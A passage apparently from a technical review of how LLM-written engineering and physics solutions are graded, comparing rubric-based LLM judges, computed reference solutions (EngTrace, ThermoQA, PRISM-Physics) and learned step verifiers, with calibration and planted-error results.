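Plausibility checks can also reject correct values. *Infinite Problem Generator* (2026), a system that writes physics problems, discards any problem with a friction coefficient outside 0 to 1. Most everyday surfaces have coefficients in that range, but soft rubber on a dry road can exceed 1. *TIRE* (2026), another problem-writing system, uses an LLM filter whose prompt includes the rule that a count can't be a fraction. A grader that applied this rule to solutions might reject a correct average of 2.4 customers in a queue.

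Such rules do little harm in a problem generator, which can discard a good problem and write another, but a grader who used them would take marks off correct answers. The same is true of the bounds in EngTrace's storm-water template, which accepts peak flows only between 0.1 and 6 m³/s. These bounds suit the template's catchments of up to 24 hectares, but a 75-hectare catchment with the rainfall and runoff from the earlier storm-water example would correctly give 6.25 m³/s.

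Signs cause false alarms too, because some engineers write a downward deflection as a negative number. EngTrace avoids the problem by ignoring the sign of every numerical answer, but it would then accept −300 K where the reference is 300 K. A better rule would ignore signs only where they depend on convention. Gull and colleagues could easily adopt that rule, since their scores hardly changed in a stricter rescoring that included it.

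LLM judges also raise false alarms. Gull and colleagues checked 45 claims the judges had made about the templates and found that 34 were true, which means about a quarter were wrong. Some of the claims were about mathematics or clarity, so the error rate for plausibility alone is unknown.

A grader should therefore deduct marks for an impossible value or a broken balance after confirming that the limit applies, but should only recheck a value that is merely unusual. For example, a steel bar between two rigid walls develops a stress of about 240 MPa if it warms by 100 °C, whatever its length. That is close to the yield strength of ordinary structural steel, and a grader might think it far too high for a bar that carries no load. Multiplying the steel's stiffness (200 GPa) by its expansion per degree (0.000012) and by the 100 degrees confirms the value, so the solver should keep full marks.

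## Can a computed solution or a learned verifier replace the rubric?

A judge applying a rubric must decide whether every value in a solution is right. If a program has already solved the same problem, the judge can do much of this by comparing numbers. A learned verifier also works without a written rubric, by predicting from past examples whether a step is correct. A computed solution is better for checking numbers, but neither method is a reliable check on whether the solver's formula applies.

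### How EngTrace computes its solutions

Gull and colleagues built EngTrace from 150 templates, 30 for each of five branches of engineering. Each template is a short Python program that an expert wrote from standard textbooks. The program picks realistic values, calculates the answer, and writes both the problem and the reference solution, so the grader has an exact reference for every intermediate value.

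The templates vary a problem's setup as well as its numbers. For example, one template describes a mass on two springs, placed either side by side or end to end, and the arrangement changes the formula for their combined stiffness. In 92 of the 150 templates, the problems follow two or more lines of reasoning. The benchmark contains 15 problems from each template, or 2,250 in total.

A mistake in a template would recur in every problem it produces, so three engineers from the relevant branch reviewed each template. They solved one of its problems by hand before seeing the reference solution. In the first round, 22 templates were rejected by at least one engineer, and 15 of those by a majority. These templates had all passed an earlier screen by three LLM judges. All three engineers approved every template only after six rounds of revision.

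### What the evaluator checks

EngTrace's evaluator makes three comparisons without a judge:

- **Final answer.** A value is right if it is within 0.2% of the reference, with some extra allowance for rounding. The response scores 1 if every requested value is right, 0.5 if only some are, and 0 otherwise.
- **Milestones.** These are the values that the reference solution calculates and the problem doesn't give. A response reaches a milestone if it states the value to within 0.5% anywhere in its text. Milestone coverage is the share of milestones that it reaches.
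- **Displayed arithmetic.** The program recalculates each line it can read, using the numbers printed there, and flags any result that isn't a correct rounding.

The matching misses some correct values because the solver wrote them in another form. The evaluator sends every unmatched milestone and its correct value to an LLM judge, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so the judge never has to solve the problem. The judge marks each milestone as reached, not needed or missing. It decides 11% to 24% of the milestones, depending on which model wrote the responses.

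A milestone earns credit only if the judge labels it "reached". Gull and colleagues tested the judge on 88 milestones whose values they had multiplied by 1.37, so that the responses didn't contain them. The judge labelled none of these "reached", but it labelled 22 "not needed". If "not needed" also earned credit, a solver could gain marks for values absent from its response.

In the pipe problem, the milestones could be the Reynolds number, the friction factor, L/D, the dynamic pressure and the pressure drop. The solver who assumed a friction factor of 0.02 would reach only two of the five, L/D and the dynamic pressure. The solver who forgot to halve ρV² would reach three. TPS-CalcBench's weighted sum gave the two solutions fairly similar scores, 85 and 92.5 out of 100, whereas milestone coverage penalizes the missing regime check much more heavily.

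### One response, step by step

Gull and colleagues show how the evaluator scored a wrong answer from Qwen3-235B-2507, an openly available model from Alibaba. The problem asks for the viscosity of sulfur hexafluoride gas at 430 K and supplies the formula:

μ = 2.6693 × 10⁻⁶ × √(MT) / (σ²Ω)

M is the molar mass (146.06 g/mol), T the temperature, σ the diameter of a molecule (5.128 ångströms, each a ten-billionth of a metre) and Ω a correction factor (1.1895). The constant includes unit conversions, so the formula works only with M in g/mol and σ in ångströms. The correct answer is 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ Pa s.

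The model used kilograms and metres instead. The last line of its calculation divides 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵ by 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹, which gives about 6.8 × 10¹³ Pa s, far too high for the viscosity of a gas. But the model reported 6.762 × 10⁻⁵ Pa s, which has nearly the same digits and a believable size.

The table shows how the evaluator settled the seven milestones. Solvers need the last two only if they have to work out Ω themselves.

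| Milestone | Correct value | Settled by | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 62,805.8 | Program | Reached (the response has 62.8058) |
| σ² | 26.2964 | Judge | Reached |
| σ²Ω | 31.28 | Judge | Reached |
| Top line of the formula | 0.00066896 | Judge | Missing |
| Viscosity | 2.139 × 10⁻⁵ | Judge | Missing |
| Energy parameter of the gas | 222.1 | Judge | Not needed |
| Temperature divided by that parameter | 1.9361 | Judge | Not needed |

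The response scored 0 for its answer and 3/7 (0.43) for coverage. The arithmetic check correctly flagged an error in the final division. This is probably the most worrying error, because the printed result doesn't follow from the numbers beside it.

However, the error began earlier, when the model converted the units. The program gave credit for an MT of 62.8 because it accepts values that are off by a factor of a thousand, even though using that value made the formula's numerator wrong. An engineer could work this out from the missing numerator, but the evaluator doesn't name the cause.

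The example also shows that coverage does not measure the percentage of a solution that is correct. The problem supplies Ω, so a perfect solution does not need to include the last two milestones. Without them, it would reach five out of seven and score 0.71.

### How well the evaluator agrees with engineers

To test the evaluator, Gull and colleagues collected 300 responses from five other models. Fifteen engineers, three for each branch, labelled every step, milestone and final answer. The evaluator's verdict on the final answer (right, partly right or wrong) matched the engineers' for 93.0% of the responses. Without the 19 responses that the engineers called partly right, agreement was 98.6%.

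For milestones, the paper reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the grader finds most of the milestones the engineers found and credits few others. Adding the judge raised F1 from 0.921 with matching alone to 0.958, mostly by recognising correct values that the program had missed. In a separate measurement, matching alone scored 0.926.

The arithmetic check is usually right when it flags something. In responses from the models that the benchmark later tested, an engineer confirmed 171 of 189 flags, a precision of 0.905. But in the 300 responses, the check found only 43% of the wrong steps that the engineers had marked inside correct answers.

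Some of these figures may slightly overstate the evaluator's accuracy, because the researchers chose most of its settings using the same 300 responses. But the answers in this sample were also unusually hard to check, since only 3 of its 15 templates ask for a single number, compared with 89 of the full 150. The later responses are a fairer test. On those, the engineers agreed with the evaluator in 160 of 166 readings of "correct" verdicts and 75 of 86 readings of "incorrect" ones. For problems with numerical answers, a program like this seems clearly better than asking a judge whether the numbers look right.

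### What matching values cannot show

Milestone matching favours solvers who take the same route as the reference solution. One EngTrace problem gives a fluid's velocity components as u = −xy and v = x² − 2y², and asks for the vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at the point (1.3, 1.1). The reference solution evaluates two derivatives at that point, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts them to get 3.9. One model simplified the general expression to 3x and calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. Its working is correct and arguably neater, but it matched only one of the three milestones.

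*PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of Olympiad-level physics problems, treats such solutions more fairly because it accepts any valid route. Its graders split the model's own derivation into steps and give each step 1 point if it is correct, 0.5 if the idea is right but the execution is flawed, and 0 if it is wrong. But someone has to judge each step, which EngTrace was designed to avoid wherever possible.

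Matching does not check signs, as the section on plausibility discussed, or the formula written next to a number. The hydraulic radius of a channel is the flow area divided by the length of the wetted edge, R = A/P. Gull and colleagues changed this formula to R = P/A in a correct solution but left the calculation as 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m. The altered solution passed all the numerical checks. The dimensional check from the section on units would have caught the error, because R is a length and P/A is one divided by a length, but it would not catch a misstated rule with the right dimensions.

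An early mistake also makes later milestones wrong, even if the solver does everything else correctly. The arithmetic check partly makes up for this, because if a solver miscalculates the friction factor and then uses the wrong value correctly, the program flags only the line with the miscalculation. This is close to the exam rule of carrying an error forward, but EngTrace reports the flags separately and doesn't use them to restore lost marks.

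### ThermoQA: computing the properties of fluids

A designer can also use existing engineering software to produce the reference values. *THERMOQA* (Düzkar, 2026) does this for 293 thermodynamics problems about water, air and the refrigerant R-134a. The properties of water and R-134a come from the software CoolProp, and those of air come from NASA formulas. The hardest problems cover complete power and refrigeration cycles, with 15 to 60 numerical steps in each solution.

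Every step has a weight that reflects its importance to an engineer. A property at the inlet may have a weight of 1 or 2, while net power or overall efficiency has a weight of 4 to 6. The score is the total weight of the correct steps divided by the total weight of all steps.

A value passes if it is within 2% of the reference or within 0.5 of it in absolute terms, whichever is more generous. The absolute allowance is too loose for small values. Düzkar found that it passed efficiencies with errors above 20% and reduced it to 0.02 for dimensionless quantities, but the published rule still allows 0.5 for other small values. A kilogram of liquid water occupies about 0.001 m³, so an answer of 0.4 m³/kg would pass despite being 400 times too large.

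ThermoQA also reads answers generously. A program extracts the values using fixed patterns, GPT-4.1 mini extracts them again, and the scorer keeps whichever value is correct. This prevents a model from losing marks for an unusual format, but it gives some responses two chances to be right. The second extraction also covers any reasoning that the model's provider makes visible, so a value that the model later abandoned might count.

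Partial credit can make a longer problem look easier. When problems also asked for exergy, a measure of the useful work available, Grok 4's average score rose from 82.2% to 94.3%. Düzkar attributes the rise to the extra steps being simple, heavily weighted formulas that the model applies to values it has already found.

Even accurate software can give an unsuitable reference if its conventions differ from those students use, so a designer has to choose both carefully. CoolProp's values for air differ by about 126 kJ/kg from those in textbook tables, so a student who used the tables correctly would have failed. Düzkar chose the NASA formulas to avoid this.

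Some regime errors do show up in these checks. A few of the gas-turbine problems specify that the heat capacity of air varies with temperature, so the usual formula for constant heat capacity gives wrong temperatures. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept using that formula and scored 69.7% and 48.4% on two types of these problems. The low scores were evidence of an error, but someone had to read the responses to identify the formula as the cause.

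### PRISM-Physics: matching formulas

A program can compare formulas as well as values. *PRISM-PHYSICS* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) does this for physics problems. It represents each reference solution as a graph in which every node is a formula and arrows run from each formula to the ones that depend on it. For the water pipe, arrows would run from the Reynolds number to the friction factor and on to the pressure drop, and another would run from the dynamic pressure to the pressure drop.

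To compare two equations, the program first puts their constants and units into a standard form. It then picks one variable, gives the others random values, solves both equations for the chosen variable and compares the results. It repeats this several times. The equations f = 64/Re and f × Re = 64 would match, but an equation with ρV² in place of ½ρV² would not match the original, so the method catches the missing factor of a half that a dimensional check can't detect.

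When a formula matches, the response also gets credit for every formula that leads to it:

Score = (matched formulas + all the formulas that lead to them) / all formulas in the graph

A response that contains the right friction formula and dynamic pressure would score 3/4 on the pipe problem, because the friction formula also earns credit for the earlier Reynolds number step. EngJudge instead carries deductions forward from early stages to later ones.

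Passing credit backwards helps a solver who skips an obvious step, but it can also give credit for a necessary step that the solver never did. The solver who assumed a friction factor of 0.02 still used the Darcy–Weisbach equation. If the last node of the graph is that equation in symbols, the response matches it and scores 4/4 without calculating the Reynolds number. The misstated hydraulic radius would probably go unpenalized too, because a correct formula later in the solution would also earn credit for the correct radius.

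Zhao and colleagues prove that this is the only acceptable scoring rule under certain conditions, one of which is that a matched formula must earn credit for the formulas that lead to it. The proof therefore shows that the rule is consistent, but not whether a solver deserves credit for a step they didn't write.

Recognising equivalent formulas is also harder in practice than the procedure suggests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 randomly chosen problems from PRISM-Physics. The benchmark's grader rejected 74 answers. Physicists who reviewed these rejections attributed 48 to the grader, 26 to flawed problems and none to the model. The model's average score rose from 13% under the original grader to about 95% after the researchers removed the flawed problems and used an LLM judge to compare the answers with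 the references.

The physicists looked only at final answers, so they didn't measure how often the step scores are wrong. A program that fails to recognise correct final answers will probably have trouble with intermediate formulas too. In another benchmark that Ansari and colleagues audited, a rule-based grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference was written as the equivalent √6P/18. In this case, an LLM judge with a correct reference was clearly the better grader. The argument for avoiding LLM judges is much stronger when a program has to compare only numbers.

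### Letting the generator fill in the rubric

A designer can use a computed solution and a rubric together, because the program that computes the solution can also complete the rubric's criteria. The designer writes each criterion once, with blanks for the values. For the pipe, one criterion might be "Does the response find a Reynolds number between ___ and ___?" The program fills in the limits for each new problem, and an LLM judge answers yes or no.

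The criteria can cover reasoning as well as numbers. The generator can determine whether the flow is laminar or turbulent, so it can add a criterion that the response must establish this before choosing a friction formula. This could catch the solution that used the Blasius formula at a Reynolds number of 1,190, which passes the numerical checks. The judge can still make mistakes, but it only has to check whether the response established the regime and doesn't have to work it out itself.

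### How a learned verifier works

Templates and fluid-property software help only if someone can solve the problem in advance. A learned verifier needs no solution to the problem it is grading. Researchers developed such verifiers mainly on mathematics between 2022 and 2024. The training usually goes like this:

1. Collect many solutions written by language models and divide them into steps.
2. Label each step right or wrong, or estimate how likely it is to be right.
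3. Train a model to predict the label from the problem and the solution so far.
4. Have the trained model score each step of a new solution from 0 to 1, and count a step as wrong if its score is below a threshold, often 0.5.

Labels from people are expensive. It is cheaper to label a step automatically, based on how often a language model reaches the right answer from it, but Gull and colleagues note that these labels are noisy. A correct step in a difficult problem can get a low label because the model seldom finishes the solution.

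The automatic method also has the same weakness as outcome grading. If a solver uses the Blasius formula at a Reynolds number of 1,190, nearly every careful continuation will reach the correct 121 kPa. The misused formula therefore gets a high label, and the verifier learns to rate the step as good.

### Testing learned verifiers on engineering solutions

Gull and colleagues tested three openly available verifiers on their 300 labelled responses. Two were versions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Alibaba trained for mathematics. The third, VersaPRM, was trained on synthetic reasoning from several fields.

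The best of the three verifiers ranked the steps well, with an AUROC of 0.825. Given a random correct step and a random incorrect one, it scored the correct step higher 82.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

But when that verifier flagged a step in a solution with a correct final answer, it was right only 24.6% of the time. Across all responses, 53.9% of its flags were right.

A verifier can rank steps well and have a fairly low false-alarm rate, yet most of its flags can still be wrong if errors are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 out of 1,000 steps are wrong. A verifier that catches 18 of them and flags 6% of the 970 right steps will raise about 58 false alarms, so only 18 of its 76 flags, or 24%, will be correct.

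On responses held back for testing, Gull and colleagues found no threshold, however strict, at which 80% of the flags inside correct answers were right. For EngTrace's simple arithmetic check, the figure on such answers was 81.7%. It would therefore be unfair to take marks off every step that a learned verifier flags, but the verifier could still be useful for picking the most promising of several solutions or deciding which steps an engineer should read first.

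This test gives little evidence of whether learned verifiers notice misused formulas, because 175 of the 178 wrong steps that the engineers found inside correct answers were calculation slips. A program can find many of those slips by recalculating the line, so a grader needs a verifier more for other kinds of error.

Training on mathematics may explain part of the poor result. Gull and colleagues cite evidence that verifiers trained on mathematics generalise badly to other fields. Most research on these verifiers also concerns mathematics. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), for example, used the smaller Qwen verifier as its main baseline and tested individual steps on mathematical problems.

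*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) extends step checking beyond mathematics by combining a learned verifier with a program that checks steps symbolically. The program includes 20 operations from mechanics and waves, such as Newton's second law, Hooke's law for springs and Snell's law for the bending of light. When the program can't check a step, the learned verifier scores it. This happened for 38.5% of the operations in a set of geometry problems. The physics operations bring the system closer to a verifier for engineering, but none covers pipe flow or heat transfer.

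*PRIME* (2026) is a benchmark for testing verifiers on mathematics and engineering problems. Experts labelled whether each final answer is right and whether the reasoning is sound. Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, scored 67.7 out of 100 on final answers and 65.9 on the label that also accounts for the reasoning. It had trouble even with the final answers, as did the grader in PRISM-Physics.

A verifier trained on labelled engineering steps might do much better than the three in EngTrace's test. Gull and colleagues suggest using their reference solutions as feedback for training, which would provide many engineering examples. But if the labels came only from matching values, the verifier would learn to accept a misstated rule whenever the numbers were right. It would also need examples in which experts had marked such rules as errors.

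### Choosing between the three

For a benchmark, it is probably best for now to have a program check the numbers and an LLM judge check the formulas and assumptions. An engineer with a new calculation usually has no computed solution to compare it with, so the choice is between a rubric and a learned verifier. The rubric's verdicts are easier to dispute.

| Approach | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
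|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with a rubric | Clear criteria and, ideally, a reference solution | Wrong formulas, unstated assumptions and implausible values, if the judge recognises them | Errors that look reasonable, and limits that the judge doesn't know or apply |
| Computed solution | A program that solves the problem, and engineers to check the program | Wrong final answers, missing intermediate values and many arithmetic slips | Valid alternative routes, and misstated or misused rules that leave the numbers right |
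| Learned verifier | Many labelled steps, preferably from engineering | Suspicious steps, even when nobody has solved the problem | Errors unlike those in its training; it also flags many correct steps |

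## How far can the grades be trusted?

Graders still rely mostly on LLM judges to decide whether formulas and assumptions are right, and these judges can be wrong. Researchers test them by comparing their scores with an engineer's for the same solutions, or by planting known errors in correct solutions and counting how many the judges find. So far, judges have looked much better on the score comparison than on the planted errors.

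### How weighted kappa works

The usual measure of agreement is weighted kappa. Suppose an engineer and a judge both score 20 solutions for unit consistency on TPS-CalcBench's scale from 0 to 2. The counts below are invented.

| Engineer's score | Judge gives 0 | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 |

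The two give the same score to 17 of the 20 solutions, or 85%. But both give a 2 to most solutions, so they would often agree by luck. Weighted kappa corrects for luck, and it counts a two-point gap as worse than a one-point gap:

1. Find the average gap between the two scores. Two solutions have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of 2, so the average is 4/20 = 0.2.
2. Find the average gap if the judge had handed out the same scores at random. The engineer's zeros would then be 1.6 points off on average, the ones 0.8 and the twos 0.4, which gives (4 × 1.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.4)/20 = 0.72.
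3. Divide the real gap by the random one and subtract the result from 1.

κ = 1 − 0.2/0.72 ≈ 0.72

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than luck gives 0. Some researchers square the gaps first, which would give 0.73 here.

Kappa doesn't show which grader is more generous. In this example the judge gives the higher score in all three disagreements, and its average is 1.6 to the engineer's 1.4. A calibration study should therefore also report this difference, which is the judge's bias.

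Kappa also depends on how varied the scores are. Gull and colleagues had three experts approve or reject 30 problem templates in electrical engineering, and the experts were unanimous on 27. Their kappa, in an unweighted version for more than two raters, was only 0.365, because just 5 of their 90 decisions were rejections and chance alone would have produced almost as much agreement. Conversely, a calibration sample that mixes very good and very bad solutions can give a high kappa even if the judge is poor at telling good solutions from slightly flawed ones.

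### TPS-CalcBench's calibration

Zheng and colleagues had one domain expert score 62 items on the same eight criteria their judge used. The sample contained 20 to 22 each of numerical calculations, derivations and comparisons. A positive bias in the table means the judge gave higher scores than the expert.

| Criterion | Weighted kappa | Judge's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter identification | 0.82 | +0.02 |
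| Unit consistency | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| Formula selection | 0.78 | −0.04 |
| Presentation clarity | 0.76 | +0.04 |
| Result interpretation | 0.74 | +0.09 |
| Assumption justification | 0.72 | +0.06 |
| Calculation accuracy | 0.71 | +0.08 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.68 | +0.11 |

Agreement was highest on parameters, units and formulas, where the judge can compare the solution with the problem and the reference. It was lowest on plausibility, where the judge was also most lenient. Agreement was also low on calculation accuracy, which is more surprising because a judge with a reference solution can check many of the numbers. This is another reason to have a program check them.

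With the rubric's weights, the biases add up to only about 1.6 points out of 100. Zheng and colleagues allow for an error of 3 to 5 points in a model's average score, which seems sensible given the sample size.

Averages can hide large disagreements on single solutions, though. In 7 of the 62 items (11%), the judge and the expert were two points apart on at least one criterion, meaning one gave full marks and the other gave none. A third reviewer settled those seven cases. At the same rate, a run of 400 solutions would contain about 45 such disagreements, and nobody would know which ones they were. For an engineer relying on the score for one calculation, these disagreements matter more than the average bias.

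Zheng and colleagues also ranked six models by the expert's scores and by the judge's, and found a rank correlation of 0.94. With no ties, this means the two rankings differed only in the order of one pair of neighbours. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders would match the expert's at least this closely, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck.

It was probably not a hard test, however. The paper doesn't name the six models, and the twelve ranked models score from about 13 to 88. If the six included some of the weakest, almost any judge would have put them at the bottom. Six of the twelve score between 75 and 82. If each item was one model's solution, the expert saw only about ten solutions per model, too few to confirm the order of models that close together.

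### How well engineers agree with each other

We can't tell from a single expert's scores whether the judge's kappa of 0.68 on plausibility is good or bad. If two aerospace engineers would agree with each other at only 0.70, the judge is doing about as well as we could expect, but if they would agree at 0.95, it is missing things that engineers see.

Gull and colleagues measured how closely the engineers who labelled their 300 responses agreed with each other. The engineers did not know which model had written each response. Their kappa was 0.966 on final answers, 0.880 on whether a response reached each milestone and 0.781 on whether each step was correct. They disagreed on 255 distinct steps, which they then reviewed again without seeing who had given which label.

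Each engineer also relabelled seven responses without seeing the earlier labels, and agreed with their own first pass at a kappa of 0.828, so even a careful engineer doesn't grade steps exactly the same way twice. This makes TPS-CalcBench's figures look respectable, but the two studies can't be compared directly because TPS-CalcBench used a three-point scale for whole solutions in aerospace, while the other study used labels for individual steps in five other branches of engineering.

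Plausibility also seems to be a little harder for people to judge. When the experts scored EngTrace's templates from 1 to 5, their agreement was 0.947 for physical plausibility and 0.980 for mathematical correctness, on a measure that isn't lowered when scores cluster at one end of the scale.

Agreement between LLM judges is much weaker evidence, because the judges can all miss the same errors. The three judges that screened the same templates agreed closely on which ones needed human review, scoring 0.93 out of 1 for agreement in their second pass, but they passed templates that most of the experts then rejected.

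### A pilot with an impossible score

Before the 62-item study, Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot on three solutions, one of each type. The judge's overall score was 92.4 out of 100, compared with a human score of 65.1. The widest gap was on units, where the judge averaged 1.79 out of 2 and the human scores averaged 0.73. The judge's scores were also higher than the human scores by 0.93 points on plausibility and 0.78 on parameters.

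The judge's measured bias on units then fell from 1.06 in the pilot to −0.01 in the larger study. Zheng and colleagues credit better anchor examples and a more structured prompt. That is plausible, but as they acknowledge, the pilot's three solutions are far too few to measure the original bias. They could have tested the explanation by also running the old prompt on the 62 items.

The pilot's numbers also contain an error. The mean human score for presentation clarity is 2.22, but the rubric's scale ends at 2. The mean of three whole-number scores must also be a whole number or end in .33 or .67, yet 15 of the 16 means in the pilot's table, such as 1.01 and 1.79, don't. Half marks or several markers might explain some of these.

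This has little effect on the overall comparison, because capping the clarity score at 2 would lower the human total by about one point and the judge would still be far too generous. But the pilot supports only the general conclusion that an LLM judge can be badly miscalibrated before anyone checks it against a person. Anyone relying on the larger study should check its item-by-item scores, which Zheng and colleagues say they stored for public audit.

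### EngJudge's correlation of 0.975

Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between EngJudge's scores and human scores, with an average difference of 0.67 points out of 10. These figures measure something different from TPS-CalcBench's, which look far worse.

The raters were nine undergraduate and graduate students with strong backgrounds in the subjects. Each worked through four randomly chosen problems with solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every stage of a solution, the procedure was:

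1. The student marked the stage correct or incorrect without seeing EngJudge's score.
2. The student then saw the reference solution, EngJudge's score and its reasons for any deductions.
3. The student rated that score on a five-point scale from "much too low" to "much too high".

The students rated EngJudge's scores instead of giving their own, and Wasiq and colleagues used those ratings to calculate a human score. "Much too low" added 2 points to EngJudge's score, "slightly too low" added 1, "about right" changed nothing, and the other two ratings subtracted 1 or 2. If EngJudge gave a stage 3 points and a student thought it deserved 9, the student could only answer "much too low", and the human score became 5.

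A human score built in this way is always within 2 points of EngJudge's, so the correlation will be high almost regardless of what the students think. Suppose EngJudge's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 10. If the students picked their ratings at random, the correlation would still be about 0.92. If they all rated every score "much too high", it would be about 0.99, which is higher than the published figure.

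The average difference has the same problem. It can't exceed 2 points, and random ratings would give about 1.05 in the same example. The reported 0.67 is lower, so the students did agree with EngJudge to some extent, but it is much weaker evidence of agreement than it would be on an unrestricted ten-point scale.

Under EngJudge's rules, the paper's second judge gave an average score only a third of the main judge's. If the students had rated the second judge's scores instead, the calculation would probably have produced another very high correlation, even though the two sets of scores can't both be right.

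Showing students the score and its reasons before asking for a rating could also have pulled their opinions towards the score, an effect called anchoring. To reduce this, Wasiq and colleagues had students first mark the stages independently. That independence makes these marks the most valuable data in the study, but the paper doesn't report how often they matched the judge's verdicts. With 285 stage ratings, the comparison would give a fair first estimate of how many bad stages EngJudge catches and how many good ones it marks down.

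The students called 192 of 393 scores (48.9%) "about right" and wanted to change the rest. They disagreed most with the check for padding, where the average difference was 0.94, compared with 0.36 for the check on unanswered parts. Five of the nine students thought the penalties were well calibrated, two found the deductions for minor errors too harsh, one wanted a finer scale and one wanted stricter penalties.

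At most, the study shows that a small group of students, after reading EngJudge's reasons, mostly found its scores acceptable. It can't show that engineers grading on their own would give similar scores.

### Planting errors in correct solutions

A planted-defect test avoids the problem of raters who disagree, because the researchers know where the error is. Gull and colleagues took 120 clean responses and planted one defect in each:

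- In 60 of them, they changed one digit of a displayed intermediate value.
- In the other 60, they misstated a rule, criterion or formula but left every number as it was.

Each LLM judge received the altered step and, separately, the original step. Its prompt also contained the steps of the reference solution. A defect counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original.

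| Judge | Misstated rules caught | One-digit slips caught | Original steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 120 |

MiMo-V2.5-Pro has smaller totals because some of its calls returned no reply. EngTrace's deterministic checks test only the numbers, so they caught none of the 60 misstated rules.

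The judges caught most of the changed digits but no more than about a third of the misstated rules. This is a serious weakness, because checking rules is the main reason to use a judge. The inverted hydraulic radius from the previous section, R = P/A, was one of the misstated rules. GPT-5 and Grok 4.6 flagged it, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the judge EngTrace uses, did not.

The prompt may be one cause, because it tells the judge to accept correct steps that use a different method from the reference, and a wrong rule followed by the right numbers can look like such a step. The prompt also has an "Other" category for nonsense and formatting errors. Counting those labels as well raises the best result to 33 of 60, so some judges apparently noticed something odd but did not recognise it as a wrong rule.

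With 60 defects of each kind, the detection rates are rough. GPT-5 detected 20 of 60, which is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 46%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 2025 models, and newer judges may well do better.

The experts who reviewed EngTrace's templates did far better on a separate set of planted defects, catching them in all 60 readings. These defects included a conversion from kilopascals to pascals by a factor of 100, a wrong exponent in Manning's formula and a beam reaction printed 4% too high. But this test was easier. The experts knew that some items contained planted errors, they solved each problem by hand first, and every defect changed a number. Nobody gave them the 60 misstated rules, so it is unknown how many of those a busy engineer would catch.

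### Errors that models make themselves

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Gull and colleagues also tried a grader that matches a response's steps with the reference and sends some of the unmatched steps to a panel of three judges: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Excluding responses from Llama 3.1 70B, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it judged.

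This seems inconsistent with the same kind of judge catching 43 of 60 planted slips. The results probably differ because the natural errors are unlike the planted ones. Most natural errors behind a correct answer are small calculation slips that don't affect the result, and a sensible step that leads to a correct answer gives a judge little reason to recompute it.

EngTrace's own judged step check reviews every step that the arithmetic check hasn't flagged. Across all the engineers' labelled responses, 64% of its flags were real errors, but in responses with correct final answers, only 7 of 15 were (47%). With so few flags, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. Even at the top of that range, a grader should check such a flag before deducting marks.

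This is consistent with the planted test, which produced no false alarms in 120 steps, because the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.5% per step. At that rate, about one in five nine-step solutions could contain a false alarm. If real errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber them.

### Why judges make these mistakes

One cause is that judges need a correct reference to grade problems they couldn't solve themselves, a finding Gull and colleagues take from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2026). This fits TPS-CalcBench's calibration, where agreement was highest on criteria the judge could check against the text in front of it.

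Even with a reference, though, judges can miss misstated rules. In the planted test, they had the correct steps and still missed most of the wrong rules. A judge can use a reference to check the numbers, but the numbers in those solutions were right. It would probably help to ask the judge to copy the rule from the solution, write the correct rule beside it and compare the two before giving a verdict.

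Zheng and colleagues also suggest that LLM judges are lenient because they tend to reward well-organised solutions whatever their content, but they didn't test this. Their judge was too generous on plausibility, interpretation and accuracy, which fits their explanation but would also happen if the judge overlooked errors, because an overlooked error always raises the score. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could write the same wrong solution once as neat numbered steps and once as a plain paragraph, then compare the scores.

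Judges may also favour models from their own family. Gull and colleagues cite earlier evidence of such favouritism and chose a judge from a company whose models they weren't testing. They also had Grok 4.6 re-judge 201 responses. No model's milestone coverage changed by more than 0.019, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. In the three-judge panel, removing the judge from a model's own family changed that model's score by at most 0.006, about as much as removing either of the others. Favouritism therefore had little or no effect here, but the same judges were still inaccurate, accepting nearly all the incorrect steps.

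The evidence from the other two benchmarks is less clear. TPS-CalcBench's judge is a Gemini model, and it placed Gemini 3 Flash Preview tenth out of twelve, so any favouritism wasn't enough to give that model a high rank. Wasiq and colleagues used a Gemini judge and a Qwen judge to grade solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B, which makes it possible to compare how each judge grades its own family's model and the other's.

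| Judge and method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini judge, one pass | 8.00 | 5.75 | 2.25 |
| Qwen judge, one pass | 8.86 | 7.45 | 1.41 |
| Gemini judge, EngJudge | 2.87 | 1.67 | 1.20 |
| Qwen judge, EngJudge | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

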